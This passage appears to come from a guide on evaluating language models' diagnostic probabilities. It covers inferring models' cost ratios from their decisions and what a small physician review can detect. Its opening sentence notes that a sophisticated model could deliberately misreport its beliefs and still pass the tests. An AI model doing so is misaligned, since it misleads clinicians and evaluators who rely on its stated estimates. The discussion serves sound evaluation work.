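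Passing all of these tests would not prove that a stated probability is the model's real estimate. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same four diagnostic tasks and again paired stated probabilities with decisions. They worked the action-threshold calculation backwards, using the decisions to infer how much weight models give to different errors.

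Suppose a model gives pulmonary embolism a 25% probability and rules it out. If it is choosing the option with the lower expected harm, it must be treating a missed clot as less than three times as bad as a false diagnosis (0.75 / 0.25). If it diagnoses a clot at 40%, the ratio must be above 1.5 (0.60 / 0.40). Real decisions are less regular, so the researchers used a statistical model in which the option with the lower expected harm is more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. They then found the harm ratios that best fitted all the decisions.

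They then asked the models to state their own cost ratios, and in another test told them which costs to use. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with the inferred costs, but all the models did poorly at describing those costs and at adopting the ones they were given. The method uses the stated probability in place of the model's actual belief, and the earlier tests showed that it is an imperfect substitute. The researchers report that asking for the probability in other ways, or adding random error to it, did not change the results significantly. Both studies used GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, so newer models may behave differently.

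A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will follow an instruction to treat a missed clot as 30 times worse than an unnecessary scan. A physician's approval of the percentages also doesn't extend to the model's advice about tests or treatment. If the model will give such advice, researchers need to collect it and have physicians judge it separately.

### What 20 cases are good for

A small review is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A single list that gives pulmonary embolism 0% without good reason proves that the model can make this error, however few cases the physicians read. If a fault affects a fifth of the lists, a review of twenty cases has a 99% chance of including at least one example.

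Each objection still needs checking. The physicians in the study by Prem and colleagues flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician reviewed all 17 using the medical search tool OpenEvidence and upheld the original answers. This is why reviewers are asked to give the finding behind each objection on the review form.

Small reviews also help improve the categories in a list. Faults such as a missing "other" entry, or separate entries for pneumonia and chest infection, often come from the prompt and so tend to recur across lists. Three physicians are likely to notice them within a few cases. They may also find that they interpret an entry differently. For example, one physician may read it as the main cause of the pain, and another as any condition the patient has. The researchers can then rewrite the prompt and the review form, and test both on new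 cases before paying for a larger study.

Finally, 20 cases are enough to rule out a model whose probabilities are grossly implausible. If the physicians agree that 18 of the 20 lists are unacceptable, the 95% interval for the true share of unacceptable lists is about 70% to 97%. Even at 70%, the model needs more work, and a larger review of the same version would waste the physicians' time.
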